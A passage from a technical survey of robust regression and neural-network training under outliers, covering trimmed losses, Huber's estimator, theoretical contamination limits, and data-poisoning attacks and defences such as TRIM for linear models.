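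LTS keeps the outliers with the smallest residuals, so the damage depends on how small those residuals are. Gross errors centred on zero include many small ones. If their standard deviation is 10, the five smallest of 45 typically lie within about 1.5 units of the curve. Among the very large outliers, the five smallest typically lie between 5 and 12 units away. Each outlier that LTS keeps affects the network's training in proportion to its residual, which would explain why LTS1 does well in one experiment and badly in the other.

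LTS2 avoids this because it drops about a third of the data, many more observations than there are outliers. A user of LTS1 can get most of this protection while dropping less data. With 400 observations and a contamination probability of 10%, dropping 14% is enough to cover all the outliers in about 99% of samples. *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023) still uses a preset share, with h = 0.9n in its experiments.

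### A penalty for dropping data

Dropping too many observations also does harm, and it harms a network more than a line. A line fitted to half the good data still passes close to the other half, whereas a network can miss a whole region of the curve if the observations there are hard to fit.

Beliakov, Kelarev and Yearwood (2011), in *Robust artificial neural networks and outlier detection*, showed this with the function |x|^(2/3), which has a sharp point at zero. A network trained with half-sample LTS lost the point, because LTS treated the observations around it as outliers. With other functions it lost the ends of the curve. Their penalised LTS changes the loss of each observation to

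G(r) = r² if |r| ≤ Cs

G(r) = B if |r| ≥ (1 + a)Cs

where s is the median absolute residual, a is a small positive number, and a steep straight line joins the two pieces. With C = 1, B = 0 and a close to zero, this is LTS with half of the data.

C sets the cut-off, and B is the penalty for dropping an observation. They tried C = 8, which puts the cut-off at 5.4 standard deviations for normal errors, so the loss would drop almost no clean observations. If B is zero, an observation just inside the cut-off adds (Cs)² to the loss and one just outside adds nothing, so the search can lower the loss by increasing an observation's residual past the cut-off. A positive B reduces or removes that gain. The μ in the branch-and-bound formulation of Meng and colleagues plays a similar role to B.

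Beliakov and colleagues did not use backpropagation on this loss. Their method has three stages:

1. Minimise the penalised loss with a search that needs no derivatives, typically evaluating it about 100,000 times.
2. Remove every observation whose residual exceeds Cs.
3. Train a network on the remaining data by ordinary backpropagation.

The last stage is the network version of Rousseeuw's reweighting, and it restores precision in the same way. They tried three searches for the first stage. The best was based on dynamical systems. The other two used 200 random starts, took 6 to 15 times as long and occasionally failed to identify the outliers.

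For |x|^(2/3) with 500 observations, a noise level of 0.1 and 40% outliers, robust training had a root-mean-square error of 0.022, compared with 2,982 for ordinary training. Without outliers, the errors were 0.033 and 0.035. Robust training partly failed in at least one case, with an error of 0.419 for 5,000 observations and 20% outliers. It took 1,000 to 10,000 times as long as ordinary backpropagation, even with the residuals computed on a graphics processor with 448 cores.

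But the outliers were easy to find. All of them had responses near 10,000, while the function never exceeds 1.6 over the range of the data, so anyone who looked at a histogram of the responses could have removed them before training. The experiment shows that the search can cope with five clusters of extreme values that make up as much as half of the data, but it is much weaker evidence about outliers of ten or twenty standard deviations. The comparison between LTS and the penalised version also appears only in plots, and the tables compare the new method only with ordinary training.

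### LTA and the 2013 rule for h

In 2013 Rusiecki replaced the squares in the trimmed loss with absolute values. For a single output, each kept term then has a derivative of +1 or −1, whatever the size of the residual, and each dropped term has a derivative of zero. A slightly wrong h is therefore less dangerous, because an outlier that LTA keeps by mistake has a derivative no larger in magnitude than that of a good observation.

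Liao, Chang and Lin (2013) developed an LTA network in *Study on Least Trimmed Absolute Deviations Artificial Neural Network*. They trained it without derivatives by combining the Nelder–Mead simplex method with a particle swarm, in which many candidate solutions move through the space of weights together. Kordos and Rusiecki also avoided gradients in their later work with LTA, using a search that adjusts one weight at a time and recomputes only the part of the network that the change affects.

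Rusiecki's 2013 paper also recommended a new rule for h, which later comparisons adopted. Kordos and Rusiecki give it as

h = the number of observations with |rᵢ| < 3 × MAD(|r|)

MAD(|r|) = 1.483 × the median of | |rᵢ| − median|r| |

Rusiecki, Kordos and colleagues (2014) give the same formula in *Training Neural Networks on Noisy Data* and add that the residuals should be computed after an initial training phase. If the share of outliers is known, the user can set h directly instead.

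The rule is stricter than the familiar three-standard-deviation limit it resembles, because it uses the MAD of the absolute residuals, which are less spread out than the signed residuals. For clean normal data, the cut-off is 1.78 standard deviations, and the rule drops 7.6% of the observations. With the MAD of the signed residuals, the cut-off would be three standard deviations, and the rule would drop only 0.3%. A study that reports using "3 × MAD" could mean either version.

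The next table gives the share of observations that the two residual-based rules keep in large samples. We assume normal errors, outliers that are extremely far away, and residuals measured from the correct curve.

| Outliers | Good observations | Kept by LTS2 | Kept by the 2013 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 68% | 92% |
| 10% | 90% | 67% | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 65% | 79% |
| 30% | 70% | 62% | 70% |
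| 40% | 60% | 58% | 60% |

Under these ideal conditions, the 2013 rule keeps nearly all the good observations at every level of contamination, and the level doesn't have to be specified. It keeps them because the outliers inflate the MAD, which raises the cut-off to 5.3 standard deviations at 40% contamination. With a cut-off that high, the rule would also keep outliers closer to the good observations.

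The assumption about the residuals is harder to defend, because they come from a network trained by ordinary least squares on the contaminated data. Suppose 20% of the responses are 50 standard deviations too high, and the first network learns a curve that is 10 standard deviations too high everywhere. The good observations all have absolute residuals of about 10, with little spread, so the MAD is small. The cut-off in the 2013 rule is then 4.1 standard deviations, and the rule keeps no observations. LTS2 has a cut-off of 15.3, so it keeps the good observations and drops the outliers, whose residuals are about 40.

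LTS2 can't collapse in this way because its cut-off is always above the median absolute residual, so it keeps at least half of the data. These papers define LTA with h greater than n/2, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A program that uses the 2013 rule should therefore set h to just over n/2 whenever the formula gives less.

In 2012 Rusiecki published a related algorithm that trains with the median squared residual and then permanently deletes suspicious observations. Kordos and Rusiecki give its criterion as r² ≥ 2.5σ², where σ is a robust standard deviation. Since the 2.5 multiplies the variance, the cut-off is 1.58 standard deviations, which removes 11% of clean normal data in the first round. The algorithm repeats the process several times, recomputing σ from the remaining data. By our calculation, it has removed about 17% of such data after two rounds and 20% after three.

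### Trimming within mini-batches

Rusiecki's LTS algorithm sorts the residuals of the whole training set. Most networks now learn from mini-batches, small random samples of the data, and update their weights once per batch. The simplest way to adapt the algorithm to mini-batches is to sort the residuals within each batch and drop the largest.

Huber's and Liano's losses are sums of separate terms, so if the scale is fixed, the gradient from a random mini-batch is right on average. A trimmed loss is different because whether it keeps an observation depends on the other residuals. In a mini-batch, each residual is compared with only a few others, and some batches contain more outliers than the loss trims.

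If 20% of the observations in a large data set are outliers, the number of outliers in a random batch of 32 follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 6.4. Trimming 20% of the batch would mean removing 6.4 observations, so the program must round to a whole number.

| Observations removed from the batch | Chance that the batch has more outliers than that |
|---|---|
| 6 (19%) | 46% |
| 7 (22%) | 30% |
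| 9 (28%) | 9% |
| 12 (38%) | 0.6% |

If the program removes six of the 32 observations in each batch, nearly half of the updates include at least one outlier, even when the network already fits the good data perfectly. On average 1.1 outliers per batch get through, or about one in six of the outliers in each pass over the data. Sorting the full data set and dropping 20% would have removed all of them. To let outliers through in fewer than one batch in a hundred, the program has to remove 12 observations, which discards more than five good ones from a typical batch.

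Larger batches help because the excess of outliers is smaller in proportion to the batch. With 256 observations and 51 removed, the chance of an excess is still nearly half, but the outliers that get through make up about 1% of the batch instead of 3.4%.

Batch trimming also replaces a sharp cutoff with a gradual one. When the six largest absolute residuals are removed from each batch of 32, an observation at the 70th percentile of absolute residuals in the whole data set is kept in 94% of the batches that contain it. At the 80th percentile it is kept in 61%, and at the 90th in 8%. Training in effect minimises a weighted sum of squares whose weights decline smoothly with the rank of the absolute residual. This removes the jumps in the average gradient but gives the least extreme outliers substantial weight.

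One remedy is to compute the residuals of the whole training set at the start of each pass, find the h-th smallest absolute residual, and use it as a fixed cut-off for every batch in that pass. Each batch then loses as many observations as it has outliers. This requires one extra evaluation of the network per observation, without backpropagation, and the cut-off becomes slightly out of date as the weights change during the pass.

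## Which kinds of heavy contamination each loss survives, 2013 to 2026

Most theorems about heavy contamination concern linear models. Earlier sections gave the limit for Huber's estimator as a single observation, as about a quarter of the responses, and as no limit at all. These results differ because the theorems make different assumptions about whether the opponent (such as a saboteur or a faulty instrument) can change the inputs, choose which observations to corrupt, and adapt the false values to the data.

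We can compare opponents by the share of the data each must corrupt to break a least absolute deviations fit to a large sample with one normally distributed input. By the criterion from the section on Huber's estimator, the fit breaks when the absolute inputs of the bad observations sum to at least half of the total. An opponent who can choose which observations to corrupt takes those with the largest absolute inputs. Those beyond 1.18 standard deviations account for half the sum, so corrupting 23.9% of the data is enough. If the observations are chosen at random, a share ε of the data carries a share ε of the sum, so the opponent needs 50%.

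| What the opponent can do | Contamination that breaks the fit |
|---|---|
| Change inputs as well as responses | One observation |
| See the data, then choose which responses to corrupt | 24% |
| See the data, then corrupt a random set of responses | 50% |
| Choose the errors without seeing the data | No limit below 100%, given enough data |

Huber's loss has the same limits in large samples. Karmalkar and Price found a sharp threshold of this kind in 2018 for a constrained version of least absolute deviations, according to *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator* (2019).

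### Outliers chosen without sight of the data

The last row of the table is based on work on oblivious outliers. In *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (2020), by d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer, an opponent who hasn't seen the inputs chooses an error to add to each of the n correct responses. A share α of the errors must lie between −1 and 1, and the rest can take any values.

Their main theorem assumes p independent standard normal inputs and a Huber loss with its threshold at 2. If n is at least a constant times p/α², then with probability at least 1 − 2^(−p) the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients is at most a constant times

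p / (α²n)

The estimator is therefore consistent whenever n grows faster than p/α², even if the clean share α shrinks towards zero. Tsakonas and colleagues had analysed the same estimator in *Convergence of the Huber regression M-estimate in the presence of dense outliers* (2014), but according to d'Orsi and colleagues, that proof requires about p²/α² observations. With 100 coefficients and 10% clean data, and ignoring constants, the requirement falls from a million observations to 10,000.

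If we knew which αn observations were clean, least squares on them would have a squared error of about p/(αn). Not knowing multiplies that error by about 1/α, which is ten when 10% of the data are clean.

The bad observations do so little harm because their pulls cancel. Take a single coefficient. A bad observation pulls on the fit with a force of at most k times its input, where k is the threshold, and the input is as likely to be negative as positive. Like the steps of a random walk, n such pulls add up to about k√n instead of kn. If the fit moves a small distance u from the true coefficient, each of the αn good observations pulls it back with a force of about u, which makes αnu in total. The forces balance at

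u = k / (α√n)

With k = 2 and 90% of the responses bad, this is 0.2 for 10,000 observations and 0.02 for a million. The proof in d'Orsi and colleagues similarly divides a bound on the loss's gradient at the true coefficients by a bound on its curvature nearby. Tsakonas and colleagues could establish the curvature only within about 1/√p of the true coefficients, so their sample size has an extra factor of p.

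LTS with a preset h lacks this protection once more than n − h responses are bad, because the outliers it keeps have unbounded influence. Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression*, address this with an adaptive version of trimming that updates the cut-off as the fit improves and uses randomness to escape bad solutions. Their estimator is also consistent when the corrupted share approaches 100%, but it needs a clean share above about 1/log n, while Huber's loss needs only about √(p/n).

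The theorem with normal inputs doesn't require symmetric errors. Even if every outlier is far too high, the outliers' effects on the slope estimates cancel because the inputs take both signs. An intercept's input is always 1, so the effects don't cancel and the intercept estimate has the same one-sided bias as in the location problem.

A second theorem allows fixed inputs but requires independent, symmetric errors. It also requires that no small group of observations dominates any vector of fitted values the model can produce. Any set of about p/α² observations must account for at most 90% of such a vector's length. Our example with inputs 1 to 9 and 100 violates this condition, because the last observation alone accounts for 98.6% of the input vector's length. Without a condition of this kind, the problem may be impossible for any method to solve.

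d'Orsi and colleagues also give a simpler method that uses medians. With one input, y/x equals the true coefficient plus error/x, and the second term is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the median of the ratios y/x is a good estimate. For several normal inputs, the method takes such a median for each coefficient, subtracts the fitted values and repeats on fresh observations. It needs a rough upper limit on the size of the coefficients, but its running time is proportional to the size of the data. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) extends the guarantees for Huber's loss to models with few nonzero coefficients by adding penalties.

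Many real faults aren't oblivious. A dead sensor that returns zero adds an error of minus the correct response, which depends on the input. If 60% of the readings are these zeros, most of the data follow the line y = 0, and Huber's method will fit a line close to it. The same goes for missing values coded as zero and for instruments that saturate. The oblivious model suits errors that don't depend on the quantity being measured, such as random transmission faults that add noise.

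### Why one half is the limit

An opponent who sees the inputs can make the bad responses agree with each other. In *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (2015), Bhatia, Jain and Kar explain why this rules out any guarantee when half the responses are corrupted. The opponent can replace that half with the predictions of a false set of coefficients. The data then fit the true and false coefficients equally well, as in the argument that limits the breakdown point to 50%, and no calculation can determine which half is genuine. Above 50%, more responses fit the false coefficients than the true ones.

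A method could still return both candidates and leave the choice to someone with outside knowledge. But Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* that finding both is computationally hard in general.

Half is only an upper limit on the contamination a loss can survive, and for some data the limit is much lower. Chen and colleagues consider inputs that are mostly zero. Suppose 900 of 1,000 observations have x = 0 and 100 have x = 1, and the model has no intercept. Only the last 100 carry information about the slope. An opponent who can choose which responses to corrupt can reverse the sign of all 100, so 10% contamination turns a slope of 5 into a slope of −5, and nothing in the data reveals the change. Any guarantee against an informed opponent must therefore assume either that the inputs are well spread or that the corrupted observations are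 chosen at random.

### Trimming against an informed opponent

Bhatia and colleagues assume well-spread inputs. Their algorithm, TORRENT, starts only once, from the fit to all the data, and repeats the concentration step of FAST-LTS, keeping (1 − β)n observations each time. The opponent sees the inputs and the true coefficients, then corrupts up to a share β of the responses in any way. If the inputs are normally distributed, n is at least a constant times p, and there is no other noise, the algorithm finds the exact coefficients with high probability, and its error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If there is also ordinary noise, the remaining error is proportional to the size of that noise.

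The theorem requires β to be below 1/65, or 1.5%. The proof compares the largest sum of squared inputs that any βn observations can have, in any direction, with the smallest sum that any (1 − β)n can have. The largest sum must be less than 1/(1 + √2), or 41%, of the smallest. For one normal input and a large sample, we calculate that this holds up to β = 5.4%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may survive a larger β.

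Trimming survived far more corruption in experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, but against a weaker adversary. They added errors to a random set of responses, spread evenly on both sides of zero and up to five times the largest correct response. In a sparse problem with many inputs, trimming recovered the coefficients with up to 70% of the responses corrupted, while a penalised least absolute deviations method failed above 50%. Trimming also became more accurate as the outliers grew, because they were easier to identify, while the other method became less accurate. These errors are nearly oblivious, so success at 70% doesn't contradict the 50% limit and is little evidence of how trimming would perform against an adversary who coordinates the false values.

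*Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) later improved the error bound. It studied a version of trimming that keeps the observations with the highest likelihood under the current fit. With normal errors, this is LTS. With a Poisson or binomial likelihood, it also works for counts and proportions, where residuals of different observations are not directly comparable.

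Their algorithm first discards the εn responses with the largest absolute values. It then alternates between keeping the (1 − 2ε)n observations with the highest likelihood and refitting, and stops when the likelihood barely improves. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the distance from the true coefficients is then at most a constant times

σ ε log(1/ε)

The theorem assumes well-spread inputs with light (sub-Gaussian) tails, at least about p/ε² observations, and an ε below some small unspecified constant. The opponent may choose which responses to corrupt after seeing everything.

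The theorem holds although the algorithm may stop at a local minimum. The argument runs as follows:

1. The fit has kept some outliers and therefore dropped at least as many good observations.
2. Each kept outlier has a residual no larger than those of the dropped good observations. Otherwise the algorithm would have swapped them.
3. Good observations have light-tailed noise and inputs, so even the worst share ε of them has typical residuals of only about σ√log(1/ε), plus a term that depends on the error of the fit.
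4. The kept outliers' inputs are also at most about √log(1/ε) in size, because the opponent has not changed them. Their combined pull is at most about ε times the product of the two, or σε log(1/ε).
5. The good observations pull the fit back in proportion to its distance from the truth, so the fit can only stop where that distance is about σε log(1/ε) or less.

At low contamination, then, every stopping point is good. The bad stopping points in the example with ten sensor readings occurred at 30% contamination, far above any level at which this argument is likely to hold.

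Huber's loss has a slightly better error bound when only the responses are corrupt and the inputs are sub-Gaussian. Awasthi and colleagues cite an earlier bound of σε√log(1/ε) for this case, and no method can beat a constant times σε. At 1% contamination, the expressions come to 0.046σ for trimming, 0.021σ for Huber and 0.010σ for the limit. These figures don't rank the methods, because the bounds leave out constants, but the bounds show no advantage for trimming over Huber's loss when the inputs are clean and well spread.

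If the opponent can also change the inputs, step 4 fails. Huber's estimator fails too, because a single leverage point can break it. Both methods then need a preliminary filter that removes or downweights observations that make the inputs vary too much in some direction. With such a filter, Awasthi and colleagues recover the same error bounds, but their filter requires the true covariance matrix of the inputs, which an analyst rarely has.

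### A lower bound for every convex loss

Huber's good results depend on well-spread inputs. Chen and colleagues dropped that assumption and weakened the opponent instead: each response is open to corruption with probability ε, independently of the others, and the inputs stay correct. Even against this opponent, every M-estimator with a convex loss can do badly. Their bound involves R, the largest size of a correct prediction. For any convex loss, some distribution of the data makes the average squared error at least

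ε³Rσ / 40

provided that R is at least σ/ε. Making R larger makes the bound as large as we like.

The construction uses rare but important inputs. Let the true slope be zero and the noise have a standard deviation of 1. Almost all observations have x = 1, and one in 100,000 has x = −1,000. The opponent replaces 10% of the responses at x = 1 with 1,001. Under Huber's loss, each outlier pulls the slope upwards with force k, which averages 0.1k over all observations. Once the slope is clearly positive, each rare observation pulls it back with force 1,000k, but this averages only 0.01k over all observations, too little to offset the outliers.

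With k = 1.345, we calculate a slope of 0.16. That is a small error at x = 1, but at x = −1,000 the prediction is −164 instead of 0. The average squared error is 0.30. If we move the rare input to −10,000, make it occur once in a million observations, and move the outliers to 10,001, the average squared error rises to 2.7, and it keeps growing in proportion to the range. Least squares would give the rare observations more weight, but the outliers would still ruin its fit. A convex loss has to grow roughly linearly to resist outliers, so it gives too little weight to large errors at rare inputs.

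This differs from breakdown because the error stays finite for any given range of the data. It also depends on how error is measured, since the average absolute error in the example is still only about 0.17, nearly all of it at x = 1. If the inputs have no such rare extremes, Huber's loss achieves the best possible squared error, of order σ²ε², under suitable conditions on the noise.

Plain trimming doesn't solve the problem either. It would discard outliers at 1,001, but the opponent could move them closer. The calculation for nearby clusters in the section on computing trimmed fits shows that 10% contamination can shift half-sample LTS by 0.7. LTS would then treat the rare observations as outliers because they don't match the fit, and the average squared error would be about 5.

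Chen and colleagues fix this by restricting which observations can be discarded. Their algorithm also alternates between least squares and choosing weights for the observations, but the weighted inputs must retain nearly 1 − ε of their original variation in every direction. Keeping only the clean observations satisfies this condition because the corruption is random. Discarding all the observations at x = −1,000 would violate it. In large samples, the average squared error is then at most a constant times σ²ε² log(1/ε), whatever the range.

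The alternating algorithm works only up to 33% contamination. If a third of the responses follow a different linear model, it can converge to that model, keeping all the corrupted data and a random half of the clean data. For contamination between one third and one half, Chen and colleagues use a sum-of-squares programme, a much larger convex optimisation. It runs in polynomial time but is a theoretical result, not a practical baseline.

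### Too few observations per coefficient

The number of coefficients also matters when the outliers are oblivious. We saw that with two observations per coefficient, the worst-case variance of the best-tuned Huber fit becomes infinite at 19.2% contamination. Donoho and Montanari derive this from a short formula. Let V be the worst-case variance in the location problem, with the best threshold, and let there be m observations per coefficient. The worst-case variance in regression is

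1 / (1/V − 1/m)

as long as V is less than m, and infinite otherwise. The theorem assumes independent normal inputs, errors that are independent of them, and n and p that grow together. The table gives the results for several values of m.

| Observations per coefficient | 10% outliers | 20% outliers | 30% outliers | 40% outliers | Variance becomes infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 19% |
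| 5 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 20 | 46% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 61% |
| No limit | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 100% |

In 1972 Huber quoted an old rule of thumb among crystallographers, five observations per coefficient, which Donoho and Montanari call very good advice. The table supports the rule up to about 20% contamination, but at 40% the variance with five observations per coefficient is five times what it would be with unlimited data per coefficient.

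When the clean share α is small, V is close to π/(2α²), so the variance stays finite only with more than about 1.57/α² observations per coefficient. This is the p/α² requirement of d'Orsi and colleagues for oblivious outliers, with a number in place of the unknown constant. With 10% clean data, it means 157 observations per coefficient. Huber's loss can survive 99% oblivious contamination, but only with nearly 16,000 observations per coefficient, which few data sets have.

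Both results assume that the errors are independent of the inputs. *Precise Asymptotics for Dense High-Dimensional Huber Regression under Heteroscedasticity* (2026) instead lets the noise variance depend on the inputs. The Huber estimates then centre on a combination of the true coefficients and the coefficients that determine the variance. An input that only makes the responses noisier can therefore appear to change their level.

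### Data poisoning as a test

Poisoning attacks are a practical test against an informed opponent. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked linear models on three data sets, covering doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates, and house prices. They used 1,400 records from each, a third of them for training, and added poisoned records so that these made up 4% to 20% of the training data.

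All inputs and responses were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the poisoned values had to stay in that range, so no single value looked impossible. The strongest attack took real records, pushed their responses to 0 or 1, and then adjusted the records by gradient ascent to maximize the model's error. The most effective poisoned records ended up near the corners of the input range, which makes them leverage points. In the worst case, the attack multiplied the mean squared error by 156. Under one model, 20% poisoning changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half of the patients.

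TRIM, a defence against data poisoning, is a form of LTS with an optional penalty on the coefficients. Given n clean and m poisoned records, it fits the model to a random subset of n records and then takes concentration steps, keeping n records each time, until the loss stops changing.

Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound for the global minimum, which is easy to derive for a model without a penalty. If the fit to the n clean records has mean squared error L, the best trimmed fit has a total squared error of at most nL on the records it keeps. At least n − m of those are clean, where m is the number of poisoned records. The trimmed fit's mean squared error on these clean records is therefore at most L/(1 − m/n), or 1.25L if there is one poisoned record for every five clean ones.

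The bound excludes up to m clean records that the fit has dropped, and the error on those can be large. If they are the only records of some rare type, as in the example with x = −1,000, a model can satisfy the bound and still be useless for that type. The bound also doesn't apply to local minima, and TRIM starts from only one random subset, which will usually contain about the same share of poisoned records as the full data.

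This did not matter much in the experiments, in most of which TRIM's test error was within 1% of the error without poisoning. The comparison methods were Huber regression and RANSAC, which fits a model to a small random sample, counts the records that fit it poorly, and tries another sample if there are too many. On house prices, the attack multiplied the error of ridge regression by 60, and with Huber regression the error was 3.3 times worse than with no defence. Jagielski and colleagues report that TRIM improved on Huber by a factor of 1,295 and on RANSAC by a factor of 75, which seem to be the largest ratios they found.

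The theory predicts Huber's poor result, since the attack used leverage points. The house-price data also have 275 inputs after encoding but only about 467 clean training records, or 1.7 per input. An unpenalized Huber fit to these data would have a very large variance even if the outliers were oblivious. Tuning is a less likely explanation, because the result uses the best of five thresholds between 1.1 and 2.

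The comparison still favours TRIM in two ways. First, TRIM used the exact number of poisoned records, so its h was always right. RANSAC also used this number, to decide whether to accept a model, but Huber's loss has no setting for it. Second, the attacker maximised the error of an undefended model. An attacker who expected trimming could place the poisoned records closer to the good ones, where trimming separates them less reliably. A high-breakdown method such as MM-estimation would have been a stronger baseline than Huber or RANSAC.

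*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) later tested how TRIM performs when the user has to guess the poisoning level. It ran TRIM on poisoned data with assumed levels of 0%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and TRIM's success depended strongly on the guess. If the guess was too low, poisoned records stayed in the training set and the test error rose. If it was too high, TRIM removed clean records, sometimes including ones with information found nowhere else in the data, and the test error could rise again.

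## Why a robust loss alone does not protect a neural network, 1992 to 2026

Most of the guarantees so far concern coefficients, which is enough in a linear model because bounded coefficients give bounded predictions. In a network, the weights are a poor guide to the predictions. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and returns zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by a million and dividing its outgoing weight by a million changes no prediction. A network with moderate weights can also have a sharp spike that passes through a single wrong response.

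### Breakdown of the predictions

*Breakdown in Nonlinear Regression* (Stromberg and Ruppert, technical report 1989, journal article 1992) gives an example in which the classical definition of the breakdown point fails. We can describe a line through the origin by its slope or its angle. With least squares, one bad observation can make the slope arbitrarily large, so the slope's breakdown point is 1/n. The angle always stays between −90 and 90 degrees, so its breakdown point is 1, even though it describes the same fitted line.

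Their own definition is based on predictions. For a given input x, it finds the smallest share of the observations that an opponent must replace to push the prediction at x as far from its original value as the model allows. The breakdown point is the smallest such share over all inputs at which the prediction can vary. It doesn't depend on how the model is parameterized, and for linear models it agrees with the classical definition.

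Least squares still has a breakdown point of 1/n for most nonlinear models. Half-sample least trimmed squares (LTS) keeps a breakdown point near 50% for many models with unbounded predictions, such as the Michaelis–Menten curve Vx/(K + x), which biochemists use to model reaction speeds.

Models with bounded predictions can be more fragile. Stromberg and Ruppert fitted a logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1, to 13 points between x = −4 and x = 8. They could break a least median of squares fit by moving four points, two to just left of x = −0.5 with a response of 0 and two to just right of it with a response of 1. A curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at −0.5 then passes within 0.0002 of eight of the 13 points. The criterion depends only on the seven best-fitted points, so the jump scores better than the gradual rise in the original data. By our calculation, the jump would also score better under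 half-sample LTS. Least squares breaks down after one replacement if the response can be arbitrarily large, but only after 12 if every response must stay between 0 and 1. Plausible-looking outliers can therefore break a high-breakdown fit more easily than a least-squares fit.

Judging breakdown by a model's predictions can also mislead. If the model is y = sin(θx), a tiny change in θ moves the prediction from 1 to −1 at some distant x. Almost any estimator then has a breakdown point of 1/n, however well it fits within the range of the data. *Outlier-robust neural network training* recounts that Sakata and White argued in 1995 that each family of models needs its own definition of breakdown. In their definition, the analyst chooses a measure of how bad a fit is, and the fit breaks down when outliers can push that measure to its worst possible value. Ghosh and Jana use predictions rather than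 weights in their 50% breakdown theorem because different sets of weights can give the same network function.

### Training that never stops

Werner still used the weights to measure breakdown but took account of training. Werner defined a network's breakdown point as the smallest fraction m/n for which replacing m of the n observations can make the weights arbitrarily large at some epoch k = 1, 2, 3, and so on, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

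The number of epochs matters because many programs limit the size of each update. Gradient clipping caps the gradient, and resilient backpropagation uses only the sign of each derivative. After a fixed number of updates, the weights are therefore finite whatever the data. A program that stopped right after choosing its initial weights would have a perfect breakdown point without learning anything, so Werner excludes early stopping as a source of robustness.

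The first proposition covers networks with an unbounded output and a loss whose gradient doesn't fall back to zero, which includes both the squared loss and Huber's. If the program averages the gradients of all observations, the breakdown point for bad responses is 1/n. The proof has two cases:

1. With the squared loss, a large enough response makes the first update of the output weights arbitrarily large.
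2. With Huber's loss, gradient clipping or resilient backpropagation, each update is bounded. But the bad response pushes the output weights in the same direction in every epoch, so over unlimited epochs they grow without bound.

The second case leaves out the other observations. Suppose the model is a single constant b, nine responses are 0 and one is a million, and Huber's threshold is 1.345. The bad response pulls b upwards with a force of 1.345 at every step. Once b is positive, each of the other nine pulls it down with a force of b, so b settles at 1.345/9, or about 0.15, however long training lasts. We also saw that a line fitted with Huber's loss at inputs 1 to 10 withstands two arbitrarily bad responses. A straight line meets the proposition's conditions on the output and the loss, so the proposition can't be true of every model it appears to cover.

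The conclusion does hold for a network that can pass through every training point, if training finds the minimum. Huber's loss is then zero only if the network passes through the bad response, so the weights must go to infinity as that response does. This happens because the network is flexible enough to fit the bad response, not because the pull of that response persists.

Werner's proposition also covers training with a penalty on the weights, but with Huber's loss a penalty can prevent breakdown. Suppose the hidden units are sigmoids and the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights, including the intercepts. When training converges, 2λ times each output weight equals an average of terms no larger than the threshold k. No output weight can therefore exceed k/(2λ), which is about 670 for k = 1.345 and λ = 0.001. This limit holds even if every response is wrong, so finite weights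 are little evidence of a good fit.

Werner's second proposition covers a program that averages only the h smallest gradients in each epoch. It gives a breakdown point of (n − h + 1)/n, the same as for LTS in a linear model. The formula is a sound upper limit because, as in the linear case, one more huge outlier than the program trims is enough to break the fit.

The other half of the proof is weaker because it considers only outliers large enough for the program to trim, and smaller ones can stay in the kept set. The earlier proof for linear LTS could handle these because the trimmed sum stays bounded and any p good observations determine the coefficients. The trimmed sum also stays bounded for a network if the updates are small enough never to raise the trimmed loss. But the good observations a flexible network keeps don't determine its fit, because it can pass close to all of them and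 still take almost any value between them.

Werner also describes an opponent who controls half of the observations and can change their responses during training. The opponent always sets these responses slightly above the network's current predictions. These observations then have the smallest losses, so half-sample trimming drops all the good data and the predictions keep rising indefinitely.

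Assuming unlimited training simplifies the theory, but the resulting definition treats damage after ten epochs the same as damage after ten million. Limiting training offers little protection, though. If each update moves a weight by at most 0.001, 10,000 updates can move it by at most 10, but a change that large in every weight would ruin most networks.

### Why bad inputs depend on the hidden units

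The third proposition is that one bad input can break a network, depending on the initial weights. The derivative for a first-layer weight is the input times an error term passed back from later layers. When the input grows, the derivative grows too, unless the error term shrinks at least as fast.

A sigmoid unit with a weight of 1 multiplies the rest of the error term by x σ′(x), where σ is the sigmoid function. This factor is 0.20 at x = 1 but only 0.0005 at x = 10, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. In a ReLU unit with a positive weight, the factor is x itself. With a negative weight, a large positive input switches the unit off, so the factor is zero. Werner therefore gives no general breakdown point for bad inputs. The calculation helps explain why the early experiments with sigmoid networks found bad inputs fairly harmless.

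### Werner's simulation

Werner then compared six ways of training in 15,552 combinations of settings, with 100 data sets for each.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Training data | 150 observations with 5 inputs, 500 with 20, or 1,000 with 50 |
| Location of the outliers | None, responses, whole rows of inputs, or single entries anywhere |
| Share of outliers | 10%, 25% or 40% |
| Centre of the outliers | 10, 100 or 1,000 |
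| Loss | Squared, Huber, Tukey, or squared with 10%, 25% or 50% trimmed |
| Hidden units | Logistic (sigmoid) or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) |
| Network | Two hidden layers of 10 units, or ten of 5 |
| Responses | Raw, or scaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| True function | Linear, or one of two nonlinear functions |

Werner trained all the networks with resilient backpropagation. Werner measured the squared error on clean test data and counted the runs that converged within a maximum number of epochs, treating failures to converge as a rough sign of breakdown.

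The threshold in Huber's loss was the median absolute residual, recomputed in every iteration. Contamination clearly harmed the Huber networks when the responses were raw. With scaled responses and logistic units, they did very well and often beat the squared loss even on clean data. Deep Huber networks with softplus units did badly. Werner points out that resilient backpropagation uses only the sign of the average gradient. Under Huber's loss, a single outlier has little effect on that sign, but a large group of outliers can determine it.

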